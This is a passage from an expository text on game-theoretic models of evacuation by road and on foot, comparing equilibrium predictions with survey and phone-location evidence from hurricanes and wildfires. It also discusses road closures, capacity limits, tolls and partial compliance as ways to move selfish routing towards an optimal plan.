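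People may also find out about a jam only when they are in it. *Modelling dynamic route choice of pedestrians* (Kemloh Wagoum, Seyfried and Holl, 2011) models this with a rule rather than a game. Pedestrians start on the shortest way out. Those who have moved slower than 0.2 metres a second for 10 seconds look at the other exits in sight. They watch somebody in each queue for one to three seconds and estimate how long that exit would take. People who know the building switch only if another exit would take less than two thirds as long as their current one, and people who do not know it switch if it would take less than about three quarters as long.

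In one of their simulations, this rule shortened the evacuation by more than a minute compared with always taking the shortest route. The rule does not necessarily lead to an equilibrium, because a person may stay in a queue even when another exit would be a quarter faster.

### Patient and impatient people at one door

When a crowd reaches a single door, people can no longer choose where to go, but they can choose whether to push. *Twotype multiagent game for egress congestion* (Ehtamo, von Schantz and Pärnänen, 2017) models this as a game between neighbours, each either patient or impatient. An impatient person gets ahead of a patient one and gains *g*, which the patient one loses. When two impatient people meet, neither gets ahead and both lose *c* in the conflict.

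| Cost to you | Your neighbour is patient | Your neighbour is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| You are patient | 0 | *g* |
| You are impatient | −*g* | *c* |

If *g* is larger than *c*, pushing is better whatever the neighbour does. Everybody pushes, nobody gets ahead and everyone loses *c*, although they would all be better off if everyone waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is smaller than *c*, pushing is better against a patient neighbour but not against an impatient one. This is the hawk-dove game, and in equilibrium a share *g*/*c* of the crowd pushes.

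In the model, delay does more harm as time runs out, so moving forward helps people at the back more than people who are almost through the door. This makes people near the door mostly patient in equilibrium, while more of those further back are impatient. On a grid where each person has eight neighbours, Ehtamo and colleagues find that people on three successive semicircles around the door have at most one, two and four impatient neighbours respectively. People at the back may therefore be acting rationally when they push, because they are right that time is short.

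Pushing can also reduce the capacity of the door. When the team put the game into FDS+Evac, a program that simulates evacuations, impatient simulated people did not avoid contact, and the crowd could jam at the door and get out more slowly. If pushing cuts a door's flow from 120 people a minute to 90, a room of 360 people takes four minutes to empty instead of three. In the road models, by contrast, selfish drivers waste capacity by leaving a road unused.

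*Game theory in models of pedestrian room evacuation* (2013) has people move on a grid and play a game whenever several of them want the same square. The payoffs are their chances of moving forward. When everyone cooperates, one of them always gets the square, whereas two who insist on going first may block each other. It is never in a single person's interest to cooperate, but someone surrounded by other cooperators loses fewer turns to conflict. In both models a crowd does better when people give way, but in this one cooperators can also leave the room sooner than the others under some conditions.

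### Responding to the density of the crowd

Working out each person's best response to every other person is impractical with thousands of people. Lasry and Lions and, independently, Huang, Malhamé and Caines introduced mean-field games, which replace the other people with the density of the crowd at each place and time. Each person has a negligible effect on the density, like a driver in a Nash flow over time, but can walk in any direction across a floor instead of following roads.

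The model consists of two equations. Wang and Peng (2026), in *A Monotone Meshfree-Particle Method for Mean Field Games on Scattered Point Clouds*, write them in the form

−∂*u*/∂*t* − (*σ*²/2)·Δ*u* + *H*(*x*, ∇*u*, *m*) = 0

∂*m*/∂*t* − (*σ*²/2)·Δ*m* + div(*m*·*b*) = 0.

Here *u* is the lowest cost a person at place *x* and time *t* can still expect, including the time and effort of getting out. The density is *m*, and *σ* measures how much jostling pushes people off course. The function *H* captures the best choice of movement at each point, given the crowd there, and *b* is the resulting velocity. People who reach an exit are removed from the density, and people who hit a wall bounce back into the room.

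The first equation is solved backwards in time, because a person has to know how good or bad the end of the journey will be before choosing the next step. The second is solved forwards from the crowd's starting positions. Each equation depends on the other's solution, so a modeller guesses the density, computes everyone's best movement, and calculates the density those movements produce. The modeller repeats this until the density stops changing, when people are responding optimally to the crowd that their own movements create.

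In the hall with 60 people, such a model would send some of them towards the far door immediately, before a queue formed at the near one, unlike the pedestrians who notice a jam only after 10 seconds in it. A mean-field equilibrium therefore suits people who know a building and can anticipate the rush. *Modelling vehicle and pedestrian collective dynamics* (2024) notes that people in a calm experiment with several exits spread out to balance the load, which takes a few seconds of anticipation.

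Wang and Peng test their method on an evacuation game with two exits, a round obstacle and narrow door jambs. They focus on whether the computation is reliable on this floor plan and do not compare the predicted paths with those of real people. The method computes costs at fixed points and represents the crowd's density with moving simulated people, so it does not need a regular grid to handle obstacles. This makes it easier to compute equilibria for real buildings, but the result still depends on the cost the modeller assigns to walking through a crowd.

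## Whether evacuees behave as the model says

In the queueing model, drivers want to reach safety as soon as they can, foresee the queues they will meet, and take whichever route is then fastest. The evidence fits the first assumption better than the other two. Most evacuees take a road they expect to be quick, but they tend to choose it from habit, and few switch when traffic builds up. A direct test of equilibrium would compare journey times on the roads people used with the times they would have needed on other roads. Surveys seldom record times for the other roads, so most of the evidence is indirect.

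### The usual road

The figures modellers cite most come from Hurricane Ivan, which came ashore in Alabama in September 2004. Interviewers later phoned 3,200 households in Florida, Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana. Sadri, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2013) used the answers to model route choice in *How to Evacuate*. The University Transportation Research Center's *A Decision Support Model to Understand Route Choice Decisions* (2013) gives the counts. Of these households, 1,443 evacuated, and 720 of those answered every question the model needed. Of the 720, 652 (91%) took their usual or familiar route, 28 (4%) took one that officials recommended, and 40 (6%) changed route because of traffic.

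Islam and colleagues justify treating evacuees as selfish players by reporting that about 4% of evacuees followed instructions and about 90% preferred a familiar route because they thought it was faster or less congested. They cite a similar finding by Murray-Tuite and colleagues, that most evacuees used their normal routes because they expected them to be faster.

The survey supports only part of this reading. It covers half of the households that evacuated, and some that took their usual road may not have ignored any advice, because a usual road can also be a recommended one. In Bay County, Florida, for example, officials recommended US 231 and two state roads, which many residents probably drove on anyway. More importantly, drivers who pick the road that is normally fastest are acting in their own interest but not as the game assumes, since its players pick the road that is fastest that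 day.

This makes no difference in the 600-car town, because the highway is faster whatever the other drivers do, but it matters with 1,200 cars. The table compares several ways of choosing, again with 30 cars a minute leaving.

| How drivers choose | Last car safe | Total evacuation time in car-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the highway from habit | minute 70 | 48,000 |
| Nine in ten always take the highway, the rest take the faster road | minute 68.5 | about 47,700 |
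| Equilibrium | minute 65 | 47,250 |
| A third always take the back road, the rest always the highway | minute 65 | 42,000 |
| Plan | minute 55 | 41,250 |

The equilibrium requires only a third of the drivers who leave after minute 30 to notice that the back road has become as fast and to take it. If only one driver in ten is willing to switch, the result is close to what habit alone produces. Habit can also produce a better result than equilibrium when people's habits differ. If a third of the drivers always take the back road, perhaps because they live on that side of town, they use its capacity from the start, as in the planner's solution.

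However, evacuees often have the same habits. After Hurricane Floyd in 1999, Dow and Cutter found that most evacuees in South Carolina carried road maps, but only about half of those who had maps used them to choose a route. People relied on the interstate highways they knew best, and two of these became extremely congested.

Wildfire evacuees do not always take the shortest way out either. Brachman, Church and colleagues (2020), in *Wayfinding during a wildfire evacuation*, asked people to draw their route on an online map after a fire. Only 31% had taken the shortest route to the nearest exit, and the chosen routes were significantly longer in distance and travel time. Evacuees may have preferred downhill roads. The longer routes were not necessarily mistakes. A driver in equilibrium also takes a longer route to avoid a queue, and some of these people may have been heading somewhere other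 than the nearest exit.

### Who leaves, with or without an order

The model takes the number of evacuees as given, but phone-location data show that this number is hard to predict, because many people under evacuation orders stay and many people not under orders leave. Darzi, Frias-Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data*, followed 807,623 phones in Florida during Hurricane Irma in 2017.

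| Order where the phone's owner lived | Phones | Share that left |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 125,399 | 57.9% |
| Voluntary | 114,392 | 33.7% |
| None | 567,832 | 33.0% |

People under no evacuation order owned 187,285 (63%) of the 298,437 phones that left. Emergency planners call these people shadow evacuees. The count is probably too high, because Darzi and colleagues treated a phone as evacuated if it stayed more than a mile from home during the storm, which includes people who were away for another reason. However, a telephone poll after the storm gave similar overall rates.

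Leaving without an order can be rational. Among people with no order, 37% of those who lived less than 10 metres above sea level left, compared with 28% of those above 50 metres. People who leave without an order still use road capacity, though. In the earlier example with a known deadline, 6,000 cars needed two hours to pass the bottleneck. If 3,000 more cars join from outside the zone, the first car has to leave three hours before the deadline, and every driver's loss rises by half.

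*Hurricane Evacuation Analysis with Large-scale Mobile Device Location Data during Hurricane Ian* (2024) found that evacuation from outside the zones became more common further inland. It was also more common around Tampa, where forecasters first expected landfall, than around Fort Myers, where the storm struck. A late evacuation order in Fort Myers may explain part of the difference.

The proportions are similar in wildfires. *Estimating Wildfire Evacuation Decision and Departure Timing Using Large-Scale GPS Data* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the movements of 5,166 residents of Sonoma County, California, during the 2019 Kincade Fire. Only 38% of the evacuees left under an order. A third left before any warning, and 23% lived outside the evacuation zones but within five miles of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were cautious because the Tubbs Fire had burned part of the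 county two years earlier.

In the same study, the estimated compliance rate depends heavily on the method. Phone data showed that 35% of residents inside the zones evacuated and 42% stayed, but the other 23% could not be classified. Without that last group, the compliance rate is 46%, whereas about 80% of the people who answered a questionnaire about the fire said they had evacuated. Even if all the unclassified residents had left, the rate from phone data would be only 58%. People who evacuated may have been more willing to answer the questionnaire, and phone data miss people whose apps stop recording.

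Uncertainty about how many households leave can matter more than selfish routing. Suppose the town has 1,500 households with one car each. If 80% leave, as in the 1,200-car case, the last car is safe at minute 65 in equilibrium. If 46% leave, there are 690 cars and the last is safe shortly before minute 45. The difference of about 20 minutes is twice the gap between equilibrium and plan in the 1,200-car case.

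Many households also take more than one car. Wong, Broader and Shaheen (2020) surveyed people after the fires of October 2017 (79 responses), December 2017 (226) and July 2018 (284) for *Review of California Wildfire Evacuations from 2017 to 2019*. Between 49% and 62% of evacuating households, depending on the fire, took two or more vehicles. A family that takes a second car to save it from the fire doubles its use of the road, and it has no reason to consider the delay this causes others.

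### When people leave

In the two departure-time games, impatient people all leave at once, while people who face a known deadline put off leaving. During Hurricane Irma, departures were spread over more than a week. Ten per cent of evacuees left before 5 September, 26% left on 9 September, the busiest day and the day before landfall, and only 2% left after 10 September. This pattern looks more like the game with a deadline, but daily counts cannot show whether drivers weighed time in the queue against time at home.

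The date of the order also affected when people left. Those who received one between 6 and 8 September tended to leave over the next day or two, whereas most people whose order came on 9 or 10 September had already left. In the model, an order changes nothing for people who know when the storm will arrive, but in Florida an early order apparently gave some residents new information or persuaded them to act.

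People have less time to leave in a fire. In the California surveys, 33% to 78% of evacuees left on a single day, and 51% to 73% left between six in the evening and six in the morning. Warnings came late in the January 2025 fires near Los Angeles. Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, compared the number of Facebook users in each square about 2.4 kilometres wide with the usual number there. At the peak, about 60% of users had left the evacuation zones of the Palisades Fire and about 40% had left those of the Eaton Fire. The share was larger closer to the fire.

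The Eaton Fire started at 6:18 p.m. East Altadena received an evacuation order at about 8 p.m., but west Altadena did not receive one until 3:25 a.m. Departures in the west rose mainly after the order and peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on the day after the fire started. All 17 people who died in the fire were west of Lake Avenue, the road that divides the town, and 15 of them were in the area that got its first order at 3:25 a.m. A model in which everyone knows when the fire will arrive would predict that people in the west left in the evening.

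Jiang and colleagues' data are a limited test of the model. Facebook reports counts in eight-hour blocks, adds random noise and blends each map square's count with those of its neighbours to protect users' privacy. Such data can show that a district emptied late, but not how long anyone queued.

People also do not treat departure as a simple choice of time. Anyidoho, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Can visits to certain businesses help predict evacuation decisions in real time?*, used phone data from Hurricanes Dorian, Ida and Ian and found that residents visited businesses to prepare before the storm. These trips use the same roads as the evacuation, and a queue for fuel can keep a family from leaving at the best time. In Direct Relief's *As Hurricane Milton Closes In, Population Data Show Slow Evacuations* (2024), the organization's head of research was concerned that people were leaving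 later and with less urgency than he had expected for so severe a storm.

### Relatives, property and neighbours

Many evacuees do not head for the nearest safe place. In the California surveys, between 49% and 70% stayed with family or friends, and only 2% to 5% went to a public shelter. In the Ivan sample, 63% went to a friend's or relative's house. Darzi and colleagues found that most Irma evacuees went either less than 20 miles from home or more than 100. For the Marshall Fire in Colorado in 2021, *Social homophily predicts evacuation destination choice and long-term displacement decisions* (2025) reports that social similarity helps predict where evacuees go.

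The results on unique journey times and the limit of 1.58 on completion time do not apply when families drive to different relatives. The model is still a good approximation if a city has one main road out and families separate only after the last bottleneck, but a poor one if their routes cross inside the danger zone.

Some evacuees also drive towards the danger first. Mother Jones' *The Delicate Art and Evolving Science of Wildfire Evacuations* describes stops to check on neighbours or pick up a child, which take time that evacuation plans often leave out. A parent who fetches a child from a school near the fire still takes the fastest route, but to a goal that the model does not include. Modellers can add such trips, as Murray-Tuite and Mahmassani did when they simulated families that gather before leaving, but they then need to know which families are apart when the warning comes.

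Among people who did not evacuate in the California surveys, 27% to 39% did not want to leave and 17% to 37% wanted to protect their property. Only 5% to 8% said they did not want to sit in traffic, and they behave like the households that stay at home in the earlier false-alarm example. For the others, congestion was evidently not the main consideration.

### What drivers know about the queues

Drivers need information to foresee a queue, and few seem to look for it on the way. Between 8% and 19% of evacuees in the California surveys used satellite navigation to choose their route. That share may well be higher now, but it does not show whether the apps shortened anyone's trip or sent too many people down the same side road.

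Robinson and Khattak surveyed potential hurricane evacuees in Hampton Roads, Virginia, about congestion on their planned route. Drivers said they were strongly inclined to change route if the delay was longer than expected and they had information about the alternatives. The storm was hypothetical, and the sample was not representative of the region. Among the Ivan households, who faced a real storm, 6% changed route, although most had no live traffic map. Households that travelled further were more likely to change route.

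Evacuees may also be wrong about capacity. During the fires of October 2017, debris blocked the only road out of one community, and helicopters had to carry the residents out. The Camp Fire of 2018 moved so fast that many people left on foot. Drivers could not have foreseen travel times that depended on where the fire would cross the road. In such cases, people can at most respond to what they see, as in the instantaneous equilibrium.

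### Crowds at a narrow opening

Experiments on crowds give the model better support on one point, that incentives affect whether people jam an exit. In *Non-Adaptive Group Behavior* (1951), the psychologist Alexander Mintz gave each member of a group of 15 to 21 people a string tied to a cone inside a glass bottle whose neck let out only one cone at a time. Jams formed in more than half of the trials when people could win or lose small sums depending on whether their own cone got out in time, but no serious jams formed when they had no such stake. Accomplices who screamed and shouted made little difference.

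Mintz concluded that jams come from the rewards people face, not from contagious fear. The game between patient and impatient people explains pushing in the same way.

In 1965, Harold Kelley and colleagues tested the effect of danger in *Collective Behavior in a Simulated Panic Situation*. Participants who could not see each other had to escape one at a time through a simulated exit to avoid an electric shock, and simultaneous attempts blocked the exit. A smaller share escaped in time when the threatened shock was stronger and when the group was larger. More escaped when people could signal that they were confident enough to wait. The stronger threat made being late worse, which also makes more people impatient in the game. Neither experiment tested whether the number of people who pushed matched an equilibrium, and a shock or a few cents is a much weaker incentive than a fire.

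The evidence on exits is mixed. Haghani and Sarvi (2017), in *Following the crowd or avoiding it?*, found that people in evacuation experiments tended to avoid the more crowded exit when they could see the situation at each, as the queueing games assume, but were more likely to follow others when unsure about the exits. In a virtual-reality experiment by Kinateder, Comunale and Warren (2018), people's choices were influenced by both their familiarity with a door and where a simulated neighbour went. So a crowd in a hall with visible exits may well divide roughly as in equilibrium, as people did in the earlier calm experiment. In a smoky building with corridors, most may try to leave the way they came in.

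Following others can be sensible when the people ahead know the building, but it puts more people in the same queue. Islam and colleagues cite people's tendency to follow a leader as a reason for requiring confluent routes. But the players in their model compare every permitted route and timetable, which a follower does not do.

People in real emergencies also help each other. When Drury, Cocking and Reicher interviewed survivors of the London bombings of 2005, they heard far more about help between strangers than about selfish behaviour. Someone who helps an injured stranger gets out later than they could have, and a model of selfish players omits this. Whether helping slows the whole crowd depends on the place. Giving way at a door can keep the crowd moving, but a car that stops on a single-lane road to pick up a neighbour holds up everyone behind it.

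### What practice adds

In laboratory games, people can come close to a route-choice equilibrium if they play often enough. In *Commuters Route Choice Behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues had groups of 18 people choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 time units plus 2 for each driver on it, and the side road took 12 plus 3 for each driver. In equilibrium, 12 people use the main road and 6 use the side road, and every trip takes 30 units.

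The average split was very close to 12 players on the main road and 6 on the other, but the numbers kept changing from round to round until the end. Players who changed roads more often tended to earn less. Small deviations from the equilibrium have large effects on individuals. If 14 people choose the main road, they need 34 time units and the other four need 24.

Evacuees play only one round, which may be far from the average over many rounds. In Otsubo's departure-time experiment, people left too late at first. People do learn something from repeated storms or fires, as the early departures in Sonoma County suggest. But a household that has evacuated once has learned only how long one road took on one day, and the next time a different number of people may be leaving from different places.

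Equilibrium may still be a good prediction for people without practice when their best choice does not depend on what others do, as in the 600-car town. Most students in Breinbjerg and colleagues' queueing experiment made the best choice in such a case, although they played only once. The prediction is weakest when the best choice depends on how many other people make it. This happens when there are several roads and large surges, which is also when selfish routing is most inefficient.

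### A forecast or a benchmark

Some modellers do not intend route choice in an evacuation model as a forecast. According to the University Transportation Research Center, Chiu and Mirchandani (2008) stressed that their model was not an exact representation of what evacuees do. They used plausible choices to show how far an evacuation can fall short of the best routes. An equilibrium can serve the same purpose by measuring the delay that remains even when people are well informed, which separates delay caused by selfish choices from delay caused by ignorance.

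In the 1,200-car town, perfect information about queues would save five minutes compared with habit, and getting people to act against their own interest would save another ten, a breakdown that no survey of habits could give.

The defence has a limit, because an equilibrium is neither the best nor the worst that uncoordinated people can do. The town does better than at equilibrium when a third of its drivers always take the back road, and worse when all of them always take the highway. An upper limit on the price of anarchy doesn't cover the second case, so a planner who reads it as the largest possible loss from letting people choose for themselves would be too optimistic.

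How much each measure helps also depends on how drivers behave. The extra highway lane considered earlier would bring the last of the 1,200 cars to safety 15 minutes sooner in equilibrium, and 20 minutes sooner if everyone takes the highway from habit. If a third of the drivers always take the back road, the last car would arrive no sooner, because it leaves by that road at minute 40 and needs 25 minutes regardless of highway traffic. A planner choosing between an extra lane and better information would benefit from first finding out which roads people normally use.

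## Moving the equilibrium towards the plan

Officials who cannot make people follow a plan can still change the options people have by closing roads, widening them, charging for them or giving drivers new information. Drivers then respond in their own interest, so officials have to predict the response before they act.

### Closing a road to save time

A new road can delay everyone, as the earlier example of Braess's paradox showed, so closing a road can save time. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, includes an example with steady traffic that can describe two towns evacuating to the same city. Every hour, 1,500 cars leave each town, and each road can carry 2,000. Drivers from the coastal town can take a direct road to the city in 60 minutes, or drive 15 minutes to the inland town and take the same 30-minute road to the city as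 the inland drivers.

The route through the inland town takes only 45 minutes at first, so coastal drivers use it until it is no faster than the direct road. By then, 500 of them an hour are taking it, the inland road is full, and the wait there has reached 15 minutes. If officials close the road between the towns, coastal drivers still need 60 minutes, but the 1,500 inland drivers an hour need 30 minutes instead of 45.

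Something similar happened in Stuttgart, where changes to the roads in the centre did not bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross-street, according to *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026). The same work cites a proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that Braess's paradox is likely in a natural model of random networks.

With one origin and steady traffic, the paradox requires a link that crosses from one route to another. *Braess's Paradox for Flows Over Time* (Macko, Larson and Steskal, 2010) showed that it can also occur without such a link when queues build up over time. In a version of the paper's network with round numbers, 100 cars a minute leave a town. A bypass leads straight to safety, takes 10 minutes and can carry 10 cars a minute. The main road can carry 90 cars a minute to a junction, where two roads lead to safety. The ridge road takes 10 minutes and can carry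 90 cars a minute, while the valley road can carry 80. Driving along the main road and the valley road takes almost no time.

If officials close the valley road, every journey takes 10 minutes. The bypass and the main road together carry exactly 100 cars a minute, so no queue forms.

If the valley road is open, everyone takes it at first, and queues form on it and on the main road. By minute 40 the journey takes 10 minutes, and some drivers switch to the bypass, where a queue also forms. Journeys keep getting longer until minute 76, when the ridge road becomes as fast as the others. From then on, the trip takes 14 minutes, with 4 spent waiting on the main road before the junction and 10 in the valley queue or on the ridge road. The wait on the main road stays constant because cars join the queue as fast as they leave it.

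| Cars that leave | Last car safe, valley road open | Last car safe, valley road closed | Last car safe under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | minute 37.5 | minute 40 | minute 32 |
| 6,000 | minute 72 | minute 70 | minute 62 |
| 10,000 | minute 114 | minute 110 | minute 102 |

Closing the valley road brings the last car to safety sooner only if more than 4,000 cars leave. It reduces the drivers' combined evacuation time only if more than 10,800 leave, because the first 4,000 drivers are better off with the road open. An official who does not know how many people will leave cannot tell whether closing it would help.

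The extra four minutes are permanent only because the main road and the bypass have no spare capacity. If the main road could take one more car a minute, the journey would peak at just over 13 minutes and fall back to 10 about five and a half hours later. Dahlmeier and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, extra capacity does not lengthen the long-run journey on networks like this one, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side. Most evacuations end before the long run begins, so this result rarely applies to them.

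Macko and colleagues also show that, when the paradox occurs on a network with *n* junctions, counting the origin and the safe place, closing a road can shorten the longest journey by a factor close to *n* − 1. In steady traffic the factor is at most *n*/2. Their extreme cases require road capacities that differ only slightly from one another, and the delay takes a very long time to build up. They also found that the paradox can disappear when the direction of every road is reversed, so a road that doesn't slow traffic into a town may still slow traffic out of it.

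According to the earlier result of Chen and colleagues, closing a road can shorten the longest journey only if the network has a fork that some of the traffic never reaches, like the one that drivers on the bypass miss. Officials can therefore check for such forks, although finding one does not prove that closing a road would help.

The paradox is more severe when a queue blocks the road behind it. Knoop, Hoogendoorn and van Arem, in *A paradox in dynamic traffic assignment*, describe a road that forks before a town into a motorway around it and a slightly faster road through it. Everybody chooses the road through the town, which cannot carry all the traffic, and the queue holds up the drivers who would have taken the motorway. The delay grows for as long as the traffic lasts. Knoop and colleagues consider this layout common.

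Likewise, in the earlier example with a short ramp and a narrow bridge, if officials close the ramp, all 1,200 cars take the back road and the last is safe at minute 65 instead of minute 610. Knoop and colleagues suggest a turning lane long enough to hold the queue, so drivers heading for the other road can pass it. They also suggest using traffic lights to make the shortcut slower than the motorway, though the trip is then no faster than before the shortcut existed.

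A similar effect can occur when crowds leave through a door. *Qualitative behaviour and numerical approximation of solutions to conservation laws* (2015) places an obstacle in front of an exit in a crowd-flow model. In the best position, the obstacle cuts the evacuation time from 29.5 to 24.2 units by keeping the crowd at the door from getting too dense. It helps only within a narrow range of positions, and in some others it slows the evacuation. The model is not a game, because the people in it do not choose their routes.

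### Blocking streets in a whole district

Seekircher (2017), in *Evacuation Planning under Selfish Evacuation Routing*, uses the paradox as a planning method. In her model, each evacuee ignores traffic and takes the shortest or fastest way out that is not blocked by a barrier. The authority tries to place barriers so that the district empties as soon as possible. It only has to announce where the barriers are, not a route for every household.

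One of her examples has three cars and street sections that let through one car at a time. Left alone, all three drive through the same section, and it takes 5 periods to clear the network. A barrier on the side street that one of them uses sends that car another way, and the network clears in 4. A barrier at the end of the shared section would instead force all three cars onto the long way round and make the evacuation slower.

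Drivers may respond to a barrier by joining a different queue, so Seekircher's method works in rounds. It calculates each driver's preferred route, places the barriers that would help most and then recalculates the routes. In an example with seven cars, the first barrier keeps one driver out of a crowded section. That driver's next choice is another crowded section, so the method adds a second barrier. The driver then takes the route the planner wanted, and the clearance time falls from 5 periods to 4.

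Before each round, the method finds the connections that must stay open so that people can get out, starting with dead ends and working inwards. If officials could block any of 20 streets, there would be over a million combinations, so for networks of realistic size Seekircher uses heuristics, which find good solutions but not necessarily the best. She also looks for plans with few barriers, since crews are scarce in an emergency.

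Her evacuees are not in equilibrium, because they never leave a jammed route for a clear one. Many people take their usual road, so this may be closer to real behaviour than a Nash flow over time. But drivers who do respond to traffic would need fewer barriers, and some of the planned barriers could get in their way.

Barriers also send everyone at the same place the same way, so they can direct two neighbourhoods to different roads but cannot split one neighbourhood's traffic between two roads. In the town with 1,200 cars, the best plan uses both of the only available roads, the highway and the back road. Closing the highway would delay the last car from minute 65 to minute 145.

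### Limiting roads to the plan's rates

Officials can also leave a road open but let fewer cars through, for example by closing a lane or metering a ramp. In Bhaskar and colleagues' model, the network manager sets these limits before drivers choose their routes. Cutting each road's capacity to the rate at which the quickest flow uses it keeps the completion time within 1.58 times the optimum and the total evacuation time within about 3.16 times its optimum. A computer can find these capacities quickly, even for large networks.

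In the earlier Braess example with 400 cars, the quickest flow does not use the short link between the two routes, so the manager closes it and the drivers do as well as under the plan.

Often, however, there is nothing useful to cut. The plan for the town with 1,200 cars uses both roads at full capacity, so the drivers still finish ten minutes late. In the valley network, the method would cut the ridge road's capacity from 90 cars a minute to 10, but closing the valley road would be better. The cut changes nothing because no more than 10 cars a minute ever take the ridge road, and the last of 10,000 cars still arrives at minute 114.

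Bhaskar and colleagues note that lowering capacities is not enough to enforce the optimum. A capacity limit controls the rate at which cars enter a road, but not how many drivers queue for it.

The right capacities also depend on the number of evacuees. If only 100 cars leave in the Braess example, the fastest plan sends every car over the link, and all are safe by minute 10. With the link closed, they take until minute 15. Dahlmeier and colleagues also point out that the capacity cuts can be large, which leaves less in reserve if something goes wrong.

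### Reversed lanes

Reversing a lane does not depend on drivers' obedience, because they use the lane for their own benefit. Seekircher mentions that reversed lanes worked during Hurricane Rita in 2005.

In the town with 1,200 cars, where doubling the highway's capacity gets the last car to safety by minute 50, the crew has some time to open the extra lane. If the lane opens at minute 20, the queue has reached 200 cars, but it clears just as the last driver sets out, and that driver still reaches safety at minute 50. If the lane opens at minute 30, the last car arrives at minute 55, as under the best plan for the original roads. Opening the lane late still increases total travel time, because earlier drivers wait longer.

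Reversing a lane only helps if the road beyond it can carry the extra cars. If both lanes merge at a bridge that carries 20 cars a minute, the queue moves to the bridge and the last car arrives no sooner. Reversing the lane also leaves less capacity for traffic into the danger zone, including ambulances and parents collecting their children.

Dahlmeier and colleagues study where to add capacity when there is only enough for some of the roads. To make the long-run journey as short as possible, they raise the right capacities past the thresholds mentioned earlier. Suppose 30 cars a minute drive along two stretches in turn, and each has a short road and a long one. On the first stretch, the short road can carry 20 cars a minute and saves 15 minutes. On the second, it can carry 10 and saves 20 minutes. If crews can add capacity for just over 20 cars a minute in total, adding it all to the second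 short road makes the journey 20 minutes shorter. Splitting it equally would make the first short road wide enough for everyone but leave the second too narrow, so the journey would be only 15 minutes shorter.

Choosing among many such stretches amounts to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. For networks of roads joined end to end or side by side, Dahlmeier and colleagues give a fast method that achieves the best travel time if crews may add slightly more capacity than planned. On other networks, no fast method can guarantee the best travel time unless P = NP, even if it may exceed the budget by a factor of almost the number of junctions.

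Adding capacity to such networks can also lengthen journeys. In one of their examples, raising a single road's capacity from 0.1 to 0.3 lengthens the long-run journey from 3 to 4, while raising it to 1.1 shortens the journey to 2. The thresholds matter less for a short surge, as the earlier example of widening the highway to 29 cars a minute showed.

### Tolls and other penalties

Economists have long proposed tolls against congestion, since a toll can make drivers pay for the delay they cause. In *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026) study tolls that can vary by road and over time. They show that if all traffic has one destination and every road takes some time to drive, such tolls can produce any traffic pattern in which nobody drives away from the destination. This holds even with many origins and drivers who value their time differently. An evacuation plan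 meets the requirement that nobody drives away, since people who have reached safety stay there. With several destinations, there is a mathematical test for whether tolls can produce a given pattern, but no such general guarantee.

In the town with 1,200 cars, the plan sends 10 cars a minute down the back road for the first 30 minutes. The highway is 15 minutes faster, so the highway toll has to be worth 15 minutes to a driver. With that toll, 20 cars a minute take the highway and 10 take the back road. If more took the highway, a queue would form there, and if fewer did, a queue would form on the back road.

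If the toll falls by the value of one minute every minute from minute 30 on, nobody gains by waiting. If it ended abruptly at minute 30, a driver due to leave at minute 20 would be better off staying at home for ten more minutes and taking the highway for free. With the gradual reduction, the last car is safe at minute 55, as under the plan.

Tolls do not guarantee this outcome on every network. Frascaria and Olver's example of two roads beyond a junction showed that a toll that makes the best plan an equilibrium can also allow worse equilibria. Rosner and colleagues explain that even constant tolls complicate the traffic, because some drivers take a long cheap route and others a short expensive one, so people who left later can end up ahead in the same queue. Drivers then have to consider people who leave after them, which they never need to do when they care only about time.

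Seekircher considers road tolls impractical in an evacuation. Officials would have to know what 15 minutes are worth to people who fear for their lives, which may differ greatly from what they are worth to commuters. A family that couldn't pay would have to take the slow road whatever its situation. Toll booths would slow traffic, although officials could send bills afterwards.

Seekircher mentions speed limits as a non-monetary penalty. But slowing drivers down can waste as much time as the queue it replaces. Suppose officials in the 1,200-car town lower the highway's speed until the trip takes 25 minutes, like the back road. Drivers then use both roads from the start and no queue forms, but the last car still arrives at minute 65. The total evacuation time rises from 47,250 to 54,000 car-minutes because the early drivers no longer get a fast trip.

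A useful penalty has to deter some drivers from taking the highway, but not all of them. Officials could restrict the highway to certain number plates for the first half hour and fine offenders later. They could also reward drivers who take the back road, for instance with fuel or a reserved place to stay. The fine or reward would have to matter to drivers about as much as the 15 minutes they lose by following the plan.

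### Instructions that people may ignore

In most models, people either follow the plan or ignore it completely. Pel, Bliemer and Hoogendoorn (2011), in *Modelling Traveller Behaviour under Emergency Evacuation Conditions*, built a simulation called EVAQ for the cases in between. Travellers start on the route officials give them, but at junctions they can switch to another route or destination if current traffic makes it more attractive. The modeller sets a penalty for leaving the instructed route. If the penalty is very high, everyone obeys the instruction, and if it is zero, everyone ignores it. For departure times, the modeller directly sets the share of people who leave when told.

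EVAQ simulates the evacuation only once because evacuees have no past trips to learn from, whereas equilibrium models repeat the simulation until no evacuee wants to change their choices. In tests on a small hypothetical network, compliance and traffic information both had a large effect on the evacuation's efficiency.

In the town with 1,200 cars, partial obedience may help little at first. Suppose officials tell every third driver to take the back road during the first 30 minutes, and those who ignore the instruction choose as they would in equilibrium.

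| Share of instructed drivers who obey | Last car safe | Total evacuation time in car-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | minute 65 | 47,250 |
| One third | minute 65 | 45,250 |
| Two thirds | minute 60 | 43,000 |
| All | minute 55 | 41,250 |

The last car arrives no earlier until a third of the drivers told to take the back road obey. This is because the obedient drivers shorten the highway queue, so fewer later drivers have a reason to take the back road. Beyond a third, each additional tenth who obey gets the last car to safety 1.5 minutes sooner. The drivers' total evacuation time falls even when few obey, because the obedient drivers use the back road when it would otherwise be empty.

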